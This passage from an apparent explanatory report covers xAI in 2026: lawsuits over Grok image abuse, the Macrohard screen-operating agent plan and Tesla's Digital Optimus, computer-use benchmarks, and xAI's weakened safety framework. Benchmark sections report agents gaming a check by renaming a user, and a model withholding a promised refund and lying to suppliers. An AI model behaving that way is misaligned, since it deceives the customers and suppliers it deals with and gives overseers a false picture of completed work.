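The European case depends partly on whether Grok counts as part of X. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce serious risks in their services. X's three published annual risk reports did not assess Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The Imagine team's February presentation supports this, since staff said they had built Imagine seamlessly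 into X. If the Commission accepts X's omission, other platforms could avoid the duty by leaving their riskiest features out of their reports.

Several people who appeared in the images have sued. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York in January. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, and the British member of Parliament Jess Asato sued in June. The city of Baltimore also sued in March, arguing that xAI had violated consumer protections. It is unclear whether any of these cases has reached a judgment. In its IPO filing, SpaceX estimated that it might have to pay the equivalent of more than €460 million over legal risks connected with Grok, according to Clubic.

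Britain brought into force a law against creating such images without consent, and an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced its existing one.

### Longer videos and real-time worlds

At the February meeting, a member of the Imagine team forecast that by the end of 2026 the company would likely have models that make a 10- or 20-minute video in one pass, without intervention. With less than four weeks left, there is no sign of this. Standard clips across the industry had reached only 15 to 30 seconds by November, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026), so even the shorter target is at least 20 times the usual length. A model that compares every patch with every other would need 400 times as many comparisons for a video 20 times as long.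 Small mistakes also build up, so a character's face or a room may slowly change.

The speaker added that "our agents" would do the work. This may mean that an agent would write a script, generate 20 to 40 short clips and join them, which is much easier than generating 10 minutes of video at once. But there is no evidence that Imagine offered that either.

In the summer Musk raised the target. After criticizing Christopher Nolan's version of the *Odyssey*, he promised that Imagine would make a complete and historically faithful film of it by the end of the year. Huxiu's *Grok 4.6发布* (2026) reported that he had shared a three-minute sample that looked like a real film trailer. A 90-minute film, however, would require thousands of shots with the same characters, and no finished film is known to exist.

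The team also planned interactive worlds that Imagine would render in real time. At 24 frames a second, the model would have about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame, and it couldn't prepare frames in advance because each one depends on what the user does. The presenter gave no release date, and the company is not known to have released such a product.

Musk predicted that most AI computing would eventually go to understanding and generating video in real time, but his company later moved in the opposite direction.

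### Imagine after the November layoffs

In November 2026 the company, by then called SpaceXSI, laid off about 60 people, most of the Imagine team, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. A few employees stayed to keep the product running, and people familiar with the matter said the company was concentrating on coding and Grok Bot (TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*). Imagine was still open to users. It is unclear who has run it since the layoffs. Guodong Zhang, who led it in February, had left in March.

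Imagine's current rank is also unclear. The November ranking that gen-ai.news describes uses scores from Artificial Analysis, which has people compare videos without knowing which model made them. The top three included at least one model that anyone can download, which makes it harder to charge for a video generator. Only a few people are now left to improve Imagine.

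## What is Macrohard, and how was it meant to work?

Macrohard was xAI's plan to have AI agents do all the work of companies whose product is digital, such as software or chip designs. xAI called the agents human emulators because they would operate an ordinary computer the way an office worker does, by watching the screen and using a mouse and keyboard. Musk told staff in February 2026 that Macrohard would probably become xAI's most important project. The project's leader, Toby Pohlen, left later that month, and by mid-March xAI had reportedly paused Macrohard, according to Fortune.

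### From a joke about Microsoft to a division

Musk first used the name as a joke, posting "Macrohard >> Microsoft" in October 2021. He reshared the post in July 2024, after a Microsoft outage disrupted services worldwide. He announced the plan on 13 July 2025, writing that xAI was creating a software company made up of AI agents (NDTV, 2025). Grok would start hundreds of specialized agents, some for coding and others for generating and understanding images and video. It would then imitate people using the software in virtual machines (simulated computers running inside real ones) until the result was excellent.

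xAI applied for an American trademark on the name on 1 August. The international version appears in the UK Intellectual Property Office's *Trade Mark Journal No.2026/021* (2026). It covers software for agents and programming, but also for video games, legal analysis and strategic planning. Companies often claim more in a trademark than they plan to sell, so the list is weak evidence of what xAI intended.

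Musk announced Macrohard by name on 22 August and invited people to join. He argued that since software companies like Microsoft make no hardware, AI should in principle be able to simulate them entirely. He did not name a product. Quartz reported that Grok, when asked what Macrohard would sell, listed agents for coding, image generation and automating office work. The chatbot may have had little information besides Musk's posts.

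The plan soon covered more than software. On 12 October, Musk wrote that Macrohard would do anything except manufacture physical objects, which other companies would make for it, as they do Apple's phones. TechRadar's *'Much like Apple'* adds that xAI had painted the name on the roof of Colossus 2, its newer data center in Memphis. Musk told the February meeting that the name was there because the computers inside were going to build Macrohard. A second building would be called "Macroharder". By then he was claiming that AI could emulate any company with digital output.

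The job of the emulated people had changed too. In July 2025 they were simulated customers who tested software that other agents had written, but by January 2026 they were the workers.

### How a human emulator works

xAI has not published the emulator's design. The most detailed account comes from Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer on the Macrohard team, who spoke on the podcast *Relentless* in January 2026 and announced days later that he had left xAI. The Information found the interview notable because AI startups seldom talk about the problems they run into when they use their own technology. Ghori was only one engineer and gave no test results, but Pohlen described the same basic idea at the February meeting.

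An emulator works in a loop. Suppose it has to refund a customer for a broken lamp:

1. The emulator receives the picture on the screen as video. It shows the customer's message and a list of orders.
2. From the picture and a record of its earlier actions, the model works out how far the task has got. It has found the right order but has not opened it.
3. The model chooses the next action, which is to click on the order.
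4. Software moves the pointer there and clicks. The shop's order system receives an ordinary mouse click.
5. The model checks the new picture. If the order has opened, it looks for the refund button. If an error message has appeared, it closes the message and tries again.

Pohlen called the emulator "real-time". Speed matters because a menu may close or a warning may cover a button while the model is still working out what to do. According to Rude Vulture's *xAI Ran Secret Tests Where AI Pretended to Be Human Employees*, Ghori said xAI had decided early on to build a model at least 1.5 times as fast as a person, and that current versions looked perhaps eight times as fast. He reasoned that nobody would wait ten minutes for a computer to do a five-minute job, but people would pay well to have it done in ten seconds.

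If a person clicks or types something every two seconds, an emulator working eight times as fast has a quarter of a second per action, which is too short for a model to write out a long chain of reasoning. This is acceptable for refunds, where most steps are obvious, but Pohlen also wanted AI to design entire rocket engines, and an engineer would gladly wait an hour for a better engine.

One solution is to have a large, slow model plan the work and a small, fast one carry it out. In March, Musk announced a joint project with Tesla of this kind, in which Grok is the "navigator" for a Tesla agent that reads the screen (according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI and Tesla Launch “Macrohard,” a Playful Dig at Microsoft*).

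### A self-driving computer

Musk already had the connection with Tesla in mind when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, interviewed him on 5 February. He called the emulator "a self-driving computer" and said xAI would follow much the same path as Tesla had with its cars.

According to Musk, a Tesla takes in 1.5 gigabytes of video a second and turns it into two kilobytes of steering and other commands. The car's software therefore has to ignore nearly everything the car records, such as the leaves on a tree, and keep the few details that matter, such as a red light. An emulator has a similar problem, because a screen contains millions of pixels and the right response may be a single click.

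Operating a computer is easier than driving in some ways, because text on a screen is sharp and most programs wait for the next click. But the controls vary more. Accounting software has little in common with a program for designing engines, whereas a steering wheel works the same way on every street.

Musk would not say how xAI planned to train the emulator, even when Collison asked whether it would learn from large amounts of human behavior. But according to eWeek's *Elon Musk Unveils “Macrohard,” an AI Built to Replace Software Companies*, hundreds of contract workers recorded their daily computer use for the project until researchers found flaws in the model and xAI paused the collection. A developer can use recordings like these to train a model to predict a person's next click or keystroke, much as a language model learns to predict the next token.

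Tesla had a large advantage over xAI because it could collect data from the millions of cars its customers were already driving, while xAI had to pay people to record themselves. Musk conceded to Patel that Tesla's humanoid robots would also lack such a source of data, but he did not discuss whether the same was true of Macrohard.

xAI also used recordings to find steps that people left out when they described their jobs. Ghori said that when an emulator kept making the same mistake, the team watched footage of people doing the task and sometimes found about 20 steps that nobody had mentioned. Workers did these steps so automatically that they had forgotten them, so building emulators for customers was slow, custom work.

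More encouragingly, Ghori said the team had just shown Musk a few tasks that the emulator did perfectly without having trained on them. If that held generally, xAI would not need recordings of every job. But this is weak evidence, because there were only a few tasks and the team chose them. Ghori did not say how many other new tasks the emulator had failed.

### Why use the screen at all?

Software can usually do a task faster without a screen. Many programs have an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that other software can use to operate them. To refund the lamp through an API, an agent sends one command containing the order number and the amount, and gets back a short confirmation. An emulator might need a dozen clicks and have to read a new picture after each. Agents can also type commands in a terminal, as coding agents do. The Macrohard team did this every day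 and found that it made them much more productive, according to the transcript *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*.

The team chose the harder route because, one member told the February meeting, 80 to 95 percent of the world's software has a graphical interface. He gave no source for the figure. It also overstates the need for emulators, because a program can have both a graphical interface and an API. Nobody at the meeting estimated the relevant number, which is the share of office work that a computer can do only through the screen.

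Musk gave Patel a better reason, which was that an emulator could start work without any integration. Many companies have old software with no API, and connecting an AI system to it means building one first, which is extremely slow. But a company that outsources its customer service already gives the outside workers logins and apps, and an emulator could use the same ones. Musk put the customer service business at close to $1 trillion a year, about 1 percent of the world economy, and thought it would not be hard to automate.

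For years, companies have tried to automate on-screen work with robotic process automation, in which a script repeats a fixed series of clicks. Law (2026), in *Elon Musk Says AI Will Simulate Entire Companies*, writes that these scripts broke whenever an app update changed the layout, so maintaining them became an industry of its own. A script that clicks 400 pixels from the left edge will miss a button that has moved, but a model that can read the word "Refund" has a good chance of finding it. In February, it was still unclear whether such models were reliable enough for large companies.

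Working through the screen also makes an agent harder to restrict. A company can give an agent an API key that permits only refunds below $50, but an emulator that uses an employee's login can do whatever the employee can. The company's records also may not show whether the employee or the emulator took an action. Law expected buyers to care more about this kind of control than about what the agents could do.

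Emulators and APIs also work well together. An agent could use an API where one exists and the screen everywhere else, which would be faster and make misplaced clicks less likely.

### How many emulators make a company?

In his July 2025 post, Musk mentioned hundreds of agents. Neither he nor the Macrohard team published a list of their jobs, but the post suggests roughly how they would work together. To make a program for booking restaurant tables, for instance, one agent might write down what the program has to do and divide the work. Coding agents would write the parts, and an image agent would draw the icons. Other agents would then act as customers. One might try to book a table for six, another might cancel at the last minute, and a third might type a date that doesn't exist. They would report each fault to the coding agent responsible, and the cycle would repeat until they found no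 more.

Such testers would be useful because they can try thousands of combinations overnight. But if the same model writes and tests the software, it is likely to miss some of the same problems in both roles. For example, if the coding agent doesn't account for time zones, the tester may not check for them. A simulated customer can show that the booking button works, but it is a poor guide to whether restaurants would pay for the program.

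Handovers are another weak point, because each agent has only the information that the others have written down or that it can find in shared files. The 20 forgotten steps in Ghori's account show how much people leave out even when asked directly.

xAI was already testing emulators among its own staff by January 2026. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human* (2026) reports that some appeared on the organization chart, and that one engineer was leading a project with about 20 agents. Ghori received messages from colleagues asking whether someone who reported to him was in that day, when that someone was an AI. In other cases, an emulator agreed to help a colleague and told the person to come to its desk, and the colleague found nobody there.

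These stories show that emulators could pass for employees in a short written exchange, at least when nobody had warned the staff, but not that the emulators did the work well. The invitation to a desk was an error. A model that has learned from human conversations will give the reply a person would, even if it isn't true of an AI.

The long-term goal was to run a million emulators at once. Ghori said that getting from 1,000 to a million would not be very hard once the infrastructure existed. He proposed paying Tesla owners to let xAI run an emulator on their car's computer while the car was idle. Tesla has about 4 million cars in North America, which stand idle 70 to 80 percent of the time. By those figures, about 3 million are idle at any moment, and xAI would need a third of them. Ghori considered this cheaper than renting cloud computers or buying Nvidia's chips. The plan also fits the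 choice of a fast model, because a car's computer is too small to run a very large one. But customers would have to let strangers' cars process their confidential data.

Supervising a million emulators would be hard, even though copying them is easy. If each one needed five minutes of human help a day, the total would be about 83,000 hours, a full day's work for more than 10,000 people. The emulators would therefore have to work reliably for long periods without human help.

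### Small errors over many steps

The emulator would have to be very reliable to complete long tasks. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, the chance of a mistake is the same at every step, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the emulator gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes the task about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time, but if the task is ten times as long, its success rate falls to about 37 percent.

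Checking and retrying can make up much of the difference. Suppose the emulator gets a step right 99 percent of the time, detects nine out of ten of its mistakes, and can undo those and retry the step once. The chance that a step succeeds is then 0.99 + (0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99), or about 99.9 percent.

| Right first time, per step | Mistakes detected and retried | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 37% |
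| 99% | Half | 60% |
| 99% | Nine in ten | 90% |
| 99.9% | None | 90% |

So an emulator that is good at spotting its mistakes can do as well as one that makes a tenth as many, which is why the check at the end of the loop is so important.

An emulator can also restart the whole task. If each attempt has a 37 percent chance of success and a dependable test checks the final result, three attempts give about a 75 percent chance that at least one works. Restarting is fine for writing a program, where a failed draft does no harm, but not for issuing refunds, where a failed attempt may already have sent money to the wrong customer. The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but an emulator that misreads a screen once will probably misread it again.

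Tesla's history with self-driving cars suggests that the last few percent of reliability can take years to achieve. Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving AI work, describes a gap between demonstration and product, and a "march of nines", the slow progress from 90 percent reliability to 99, 99.9 and beyond (Web Directions' *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Collison made a similar point to Musk about household robots, saying that there were compelling demonstrations of self-driving ten years ago but robotaxi services were only now expanding.

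A wrong click usually does less harm than a car crash, so companies could start using emulators at a lower level of reliability. Musk told Patel and Collison that he would be surprised if "digital human emulation" was not solved by the end of 2026.

### Can AI emulate a whole company?

Musk's case for Macrohard comes down to a short argument:

1. The most valuable companies produce something digital.
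2. Their employees produce it by working on computers.
3. AI will be able to do whatever a person can do on a computer.
4. So AI will be able to emulate those companies.

He told Patel that anyone with a working emulator could create one of the world's most valuable companies overnight and have access to trillions of dollars of revenue.

Musk defined digital output broadly. Nvidia's output, he said, is files that it sends to Taiwan, where another company makes the chips. Apple sends files to China, and Microsoft outsources even its Xbox game consoles. Much of these companies' value lies in their designs, but Nvidia also has to secure factory capacity, pay for it long before the chips sell, and replace the ones that fail. Google and Microsoft run enormous data centers. xAI itself is a counterexample, because its product is digital but it had crews in Memphis laying about 850 miles of optical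 fiber in each data hall.

Most of the work behind a digital product takes place on computers, now that many meetings are video calls, but the exceptions can matter. A salesperson may learn over dinner why a customer is unhappy, and an engineer may learn that a prototype gets too hot by holding it. Some of that knowledge never reaches a screen, so an emulator couldn't learn it from watching people's screens.

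The claim that AI will be able to do whatever people do on computers was a forecast. Pohlen told the February meeting that using a computer was one of the last few areas where AI was still significantly worse than people. Musk planned to start with customer service and work up to harder jobs, such as designing chips with the same commercial programs that human engineers use. An emulator could run 1,000 or 10,000 copies of such a program at once and learn which designs work. The order is reasonable, but success at the easier jobs would not prove much about the harder ones. Musk said Nvidia's files are very difficult to make and that nobody else can make them as well.

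Even if AI could do every computer task, that would not be enough to run a company. Somebody has to decide what to build, and the evidence for that decision comes slowly, from what customers buy. Somebody also has to be legally responsible for the product. If faulty software loses a hospital's patient records, the hospital needs a company it can sue, with assets or insurance. An AI agent cannot be that company, so its owner would carry the risk. Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, also requires a corporation's directors to be human.

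Trust is hard to copy for a similar reason. A bank buys software from a supplier partly because the supplier has fixed its mistakes for the past 15 years and will probably still exist in another ten. Emulators could perhaps write a good replacement for Microsoft Word in a week, but they could not give it that history or persuade the bank to retrain its staff.

A small group of people could handle much of this while emulators did the rest. Ghori's engineer with 20 agents was already an early version of such a company. A company like that would be less than Musk promised but could still be extremely valuable. Musk, however, expected companies run purely by AI and robots to far outperform any with people in them. He compared this to a spreadsheet, which would only get worse if people calculated some of the cells by hand. The comparison holds for arithmetic, but people still decide what the spreadsheet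 is for, and a company doesn't benefit from calculating the wrong thing faster.

The biggest gap in the argument is how xAI would make so much money. Musk told Patel that every AI company would build emulators, and that customer service had no barriers to entry. If so, any rival could copy a successful company as cheaply as xAI could, and competition would push prices down toward the cost of computing. Customers would benefit greatly, but much of the trillions of dollars Musk expected would never become revenue for xAI. To keep a large share, xAI would have needed a lasting lead, and Musk declined to explain how it would get one.

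## What became of Macrohard?

Neither xAI nor Tesla is known to have released a Macrohard product by 6 December 2026. xAI reportedly paused the project in March. That same week, Musk presented it as a joint project with Tesla, which was adapting its driving software to operate computers.

Toby Pohlen left on 26 February, 16 days after Musk had presented him as Macrohard's head. Two earlier project leaders had already quit that month, according to Digital Today's summary of an 11 March Business Insider report. Other key staff had also left, and Business Insider could identify only about 20 engineers on the team through LinkedIn and X. Molla's *Tesla accelerates AI agent push as xAI’s Macrohard falters* reports an apparent hiring freeze, citing the same article.

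Quiroz-Gutierrez blames the pause on the loss of staff, but the project also had a data problem that new leaders alone would not have fixed. According to Heise's *Macrohard*, xAI had suspended a data project with 600 outside workers. These were apparently the contractors who had been recording their computer use.

### Digital Optimus

Tesla had meanwhile been speeding up work on its own agent, called Digital Optimus after its humanoid robot. On 11 March, the day of the Business Insider report, Musk wrote on X that Macrohard and Digital Optimus were one joint project, part of Tesla's investment agreement with xAI. Electrek's *Musk confirms xAI-Tesla joint ‘Digital Optimus’ project* (2026) describes the design in detail.

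| | Grok | Tesla's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Understands the goal and directs the work | Watches the screen and uses the mouse and keyboard |
| Main input | The task, plus broad knowledge of the world | The last five seconds of screen video and of mouse and keyboard actions |
| Hardware | Nvidia chips in xAI's data centers | AI4, a chip from Tesla's cars that Musk priced at $650 |

Musk compared the two parts to the two kinds of thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described. Tesla's agent was to be System 1, which is fast and instinctive, and Grok was to be System 2, which is slow and deliberate.

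The split saves time because most clicks require little reasoning. Suppose a refund takes 40 actions. If Grok needs three seconds to choose each one, the refund takes two minutes. If Grok instead plans for five seconds and a small model then takes four actions a second, the refund takes 15 seconds. The split also saves money, since the expensive Nvidia chips are busy for only five of those seconds. Musk said the system would use them sparingly, according to Heise.

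But the agent keeps only five seconds of video, so it depends on Grok's instructions for anything earlier. Suppose a customer wrote that only one of two lamps had arrived broken. A minute later, that message is no longer in the video, so Grok must have included "refund one lamp" in its instructions. If Grok wrote only "refund the order", the agent may refund too much.

The agent also has to recognize when to stop and query Grok, such as when a warning appears that the plan did not cover. Querying Grok too often would make the system slow and expensive again, but querying it too rarely would lead to mistakes that Grok could have prevented. Musk did not explain in his post how the agent would decide.

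The joint project was a change of position for Musk. In September 2024, he wrote that Tesla had no need to license anything from xAI, and that xAI's models were too large to run on the computers in Tesla's cars. The new design is hard to reconcile with the first statement but compatible with the second, because Grok stays in the data center and only the small agent runs on Tesla's chip. Electrek thought the announcement would help the Tesla shareholders who were suing Musk over the founding of xAI, because it undercut the argument that the two companies did separate things.

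### What driving and office work have in common

Musk gave a fuller account in July, on Tesla's second-quarter earnings call (2026). He described Digital Optimus as "driving a computer screen the same way you drive a car". It would take in video and output commands, as in the car, but the commands would be mouse movements and keystrokes.

A chip built for cars should be able to handle the amount of data. An ordinary screen has about 2 million pixels, and each takes three bytes to describe. At 30 frames a second, that is about 190 megabytes a second, roughly an eighth of the 1.5 gigabytes that Musk says a Tesla's cameras produce.

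Musk stressed that the agent would watch continuous video rather than a series of screenshots. An agent that works from screenshots can't see the screen between them, so it can miss a message that appears for a second or click a button just as the page moves. An agent watching video can see that a menu is still opening and wait.

According to Molla, Macrohard's training had used screenshots, although Pohlen had called the emulator "real-time" at the February meeting. Perhaps real-time operation was the goal, but the team had only screenshots to train on. If so, the move to Tesla changed the method as well as the staff.

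It is unclear how much Tesla's experience will help. The company has chips, engineers and training software for turning video into actions, but fast reactions matter less in an office than on a road. The harder part of office work is often knowing what the task requires, which this design assigns to Grok.

Tesla has its own reason to continue the work even if no company buys a digital office worker. Musk told investors that the physical Optimus robot must be able to use computers, because it "can't come up to a touch screen and not know what to do".

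### Boxes at charging stations

Tesla was also designing a large container for the hardware, which Musk called a Megapod. Each would hold many pairs of computers. Each pair combines a Tesla AI4 computer, which watches and acts, with an x86 computer, the type that runs most office software. Tesla could put Megapods wherever there was spare power, including its Supercharger stations, which Musk said had about 7 gigawatts.

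This would be enough power for the million emulators the Macrohard team had talked about. Assuming a pair used 250 watts, a million pairs would need 250 megawatts, less than 4 percent of the Superchargers' total. The AI4 chips would cost $650 million at Musk's price, and the x86 computers, memory, containers and Nvidia chips for Grok would add to that.

Megapods would also avoid the privacy problem raised by the earlier idea of renting idle Teslas. But Tesla may still plan to use the cars. Basenor's *Tesla & xAI's Digital Optimus* (2026), a post on an unofficial blog for Tesla owners, reported in March that Digital Optimus would launch in about six months and work in every car with an AI4 chip. The blog relied on an account on X, so this is weak evidence that Tesla set such a date, which would have passed in September.

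### What has happened since

When SpaceX filed for its IPO in May, it expected Macrohard to "fundamentally transform how companies are structured and operate", according to Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla’s Terafab deal is far from done* (2026). In its June amendment, SpaceX defined Macrohard as a platform it was "currently developing" and that would "create a fully AI-operated software company".

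The same filing described the arrangement with Tesla much more cautiously. Nine months after Musk had announced Macrohard by name, it said the project was in the "very early stages" and disclosed that the two companies had not settled the financial terms, who would own the intellectual property, or how long they would work together. Electrek noted that it was also unclear whether Macrohard would be a SpaceX product, a Tesla product or a joint venture.

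On the July call, Tesla's general counsel, Brandon Ehrhart, said a framework agreement allowed the companies to work together on Digital Optimus, but he did not announce any terms for it. The lack of terms could slow the work. If an emulator learns to do a bank's paperwork, both companies will want to know who owns that model and who collects the fee before they spend heavily on it.

By then Musk was presenting Digital Optimus mainly as Tesla's technology, with Grok as the "manager" that gives it a series of tasks. He said it was "looking promising" and was confident that Tesla could adapt its driving technology, which suggests the adaptation was unfinished. He gave no release date or test results and named no customers.

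No public demonstration is known to have followed, and neither company has announced a successor to Pohlen. Musk had expected "digital human emulation" to be solved by the end of 2026. With less than four weeks left in the year, there is no public sign that his companies have solved it.

Other products now do some of what Macrohard was meant to do. Grok Bot's cooperating agents resemble the team that Musk described in July 2025, and Grok Build writes and tests software. It is unclear whether either product uses Macrohard's models or whether Macrohard's former engineers work on either one. The company may have reached similar goals by a more practical method than having AI operate software through the screen.

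### How well can AI use a computer?

Other companies made progress while Macrohard stalled. One common measure of this progress is OSWorld, a test that Tianbao Xie and colleagues published in 2024. It gives an agent 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an email client. The agent might have to fill in a spreadsheet column or change a browser setting. A script then checks the final state of the computer, so the agent gets no credit for just reporting that it has finished.

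In the original OSWorld study, the best model completed 12 percent of the tasks, while people completed 72 percent. In early March 2026, OpenAI reported 75 percent for GPT-5.4 on a corrected version of the test. Less than a month earlier, Pohlen had still counted computer use among AI's weak points. On 11 March, days after OpenAI's result, Musk claimed in a post that no other company could yet do what Digital Optimus would do. He could defend the claim if he meant real-time control from video. But customers care mostly about whether the work gets done, and neither xAI nor Tesla is known to have published an OSWorld score for its agent.

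The tasks in OSWorld are easier than a real job. The people in the comparison were computer science students who had not used the particular programs before, so an agent that beats them may still be worse than an experienced accountant. Many of the tasks take fewer than ten steps. The research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that an agent could do about 15 percent of the tasks by typing commands in a terminal, without using the screen.

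If its failures are random, an agent that scores 75 percent on short tasks would complete ten in a row only about 6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰). If it always fails at the same quarter of the tasks, a company can give those to people and rely on the agent for the rest. A company considering an emulator would therefore want to know how often it succeeds when it repeats the same task, as well as its average. Models have improved a great deal since March, so the 75 percent score is best read as a minimum for what AI can do now.

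### Simulated companies

TheAgentCompany, a test from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to what Macrohard was supposed to do. It simulates a small software company with its own websites for code, files and chat. Agents get 175 tasks in programming, project management, finance, personnel and administration. For some tasks, they have to get information from colleagues played by other AI models.

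The best agent completed 24 percent of the tasks when the test came out in December 2024, and a later one completed 30 percent in 2025. Those models are long outdated, and current ones would very probably score much higher, but the type of failure is still instructive. One agent could not find the person it needed to ask in the chat program, so it renamed another user to match. The agent would have passed a check that looked only for a message to someone with the right name.

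Vending-Bench 2, from the testing company Andon Labs, measures whether an agent can run a business over a long period. The agent starts with $500 and manages a simulated vending machine for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and handle complaints. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

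Some of the profit came from dishonesty. Claude promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and it lied to suppliers to get better prices. Andon Labs had instructed the model to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, and it might behave differently under ordinary instructions. Such behavior is still a risk for a company without human staff. Withholding refunds raises the balance in a year-long simulation, but a real company that did so would lose customers and might end up in court.

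Real customers can also be harder to deal with than simulated ones. In late 2025 Anthropic let an earlier Claude model run a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. Reporters talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in debt. A newer model might resist those tricks, but people would have an incentive to look for others.

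### Copying a product and running the company

AI has come much closer to replicating Microsoft's software, the part of the plan that gave Macrohard its name. By October 2026, mostly functional AI-written clones of Microsoft Office and Adobe products had appeared, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). xAI is not known to have been involved.

Copying existing software suits AI agents because they can check their work against the original. An agent can open the same spreadsheet in Excel and in its own version, compare every cell, and correct its code until the results match. It can repeat this with thousands of files. Nobody has to decide what the program should do, because Microsoft made those decisions over decades.

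A "mostly functional" clone may still fall well short of what a large customer needs. If a law firm has 50,000 documents and the clone damages one in a thousand, the firm has 50 damaged documents and does not know which ones they are. The clones are also in a legal gray area. A hobbyist who gives one away takes some risk, but a company that sells one to thousands of businesses gives the owner of the original a much stronger reason to sue.

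Once a company starts selling a program, it also has to do work for which there is no original to copy. Suppose a customer reports that comments sometimes disappear when two people edit a contract at once. An agent has to reproduce the fault, which may happen only on slow connections, and fix it without breaking other customers' files. If the fix takes a week, someone has to decide whether to switch off shared editing in the meantime, which would protect the contracts but anger the people who depend on the feature.

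Agents can already do much of this, including the debugging, the testing and the first reply to the customer. It is harder to tell how often a person still has to step in, and neither OSWorld nor a working clone of Office shows that. xAI or Tesla could find out by having agents maintain and sell one real product for a year, and could then publish the profit, the complaints and the hours of human help. Neither company has announced such a trial.

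## Who looked after safety in the new structure?

xAI named nobody at the February meeting as responsible for safety, and it is not known to have named anyone since. None of the four divisions or five shared layers was a safety team. Jimmy Ba, who had led research and safety, announced his exit the same day. But xAI kept publishing safety test results for its models, so some people there were evidently still doing safety work.

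The lack of a safety team in the structure presented at the meeting is weak evidence on its own that xAI had no safety staff. The structure didn't include lawyers or accountants either, and xAI certainly had those. Safety staff can also work inside other teams. For example, the engineers who train Grok can teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and Imagine's engineers can build filters for images.

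Under the new structure, nobody whose main job was safety had the same rank as the division heads. Suppose an engineer in Imagine discovers, two days before a release, that a new editing tool will undress people in photographs, and that fixing it will take two weeks. The engineer reports to the head of Imagine, whose job is to release the tool. A separate head of safety would have less to lose from a delay.

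xAI had previously had a safety team. Norman Mu, who led it, wrote in a farewell post on X that the team had worked on the company's first risk framework, its first safety reports and several rounds of safety training. The heads of product safety and of model behavior reportedly left at around the same time as Mu.

### What former employees said

Two people who had left xAI before the reorganization anonymously described its safety work to Field in February. The first said that xAI had let the safety team go and that models received little or no safety review beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. "Safety is a dead org at xAI," this person said. The second said there was "zero safety whatsoever" in either the chatbot or the image model. This person said that engineers put changes straight into the live product, for a long time without human review, and that Musk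 was trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he saw safety as a form of censorship.

Other articles, including The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, repeated these statements but relied on the same two people. The two agreed on the main point, and the flood of sexualized images in January fits what they described. But neither worked in the new structure, and "zero" is an exaggeration, since the first person mentioned filters.

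A third former employee, the engineer Devin Kim, has complained publicly. He sued xAI in California, alleging that the company fired him in September 2025 before a planned presentation to its leaders about safety problems (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). He also claims he repeatedly warned supervisors that xAI was failing to put safety first. If this is true, the problems began at least five months before the reorganization. It is unclear whether a court has ruled on the claims.

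Musk answered the criticism within two days of Field's article. He wrote that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026), and dismissed safety teams as powerless departments that exist to reassure outsiders. The blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* notes that he did not address the claim that engineers pushed everything straight into the live product.

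Musk was partly right, because a safety team that can't stop a release may do little except reassure people. But a company can solve that by giving the team more power. If safety is everyone's job and no one is specifically responsible for it, each engineer may assume that someone else has checked. Musk reportedly also cited Tesla and SpaceX as safe companies without safety teams. SpaceX is a poor example, since it has for years had a vice president responsible for rocket reliability and needs a government license to launch.

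### Two limits that disappeared

On paper, xAI had made specific commitments. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, the policy in force at the time of the February meeting, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

1. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a private set that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization.
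2. It must lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a public test of honesty.

MASK gives a model a reason to lie, then asks it about the same facts in a separate, neutral conversation. If the model states a consistent belief there but contradicted it under pressure, the tester counts the contradiction as a lie.

The MASK limit was very lenient, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass. Grok 4, released in July 2025, lied 43 percent of the time in xAI's later tests, so the limit would not have required any improvement. The limit of 1 in 20 is stricter, but someone who keeps trying could still get an answer. If each attempt independently has a 5 percent chance of getting one, someone who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰).

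xAI also left itself an exception. It wrote that the expected benefits of releasing a model might outweigh the risks that a particular test had identified. It gave the example of a model with hacking skills that would help trusted defenders more than attackers.

On 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) replaced this framework with one that covers more risks but contains neither limit.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
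|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered | No number |
| Lies on MASK | Fewer than 1 in 2 | No number |
| Main risks | Malicious use, loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation |
| Possible thieves of the model | Criminals and others not backed by a state | Also insiders and state-sponsored groups |
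| Staff who report violations | Anonymous reporting, with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation", with no mention of retaliation |
| Person responsible | Unnamed "risk owners" | Unnamed "risk owners" |

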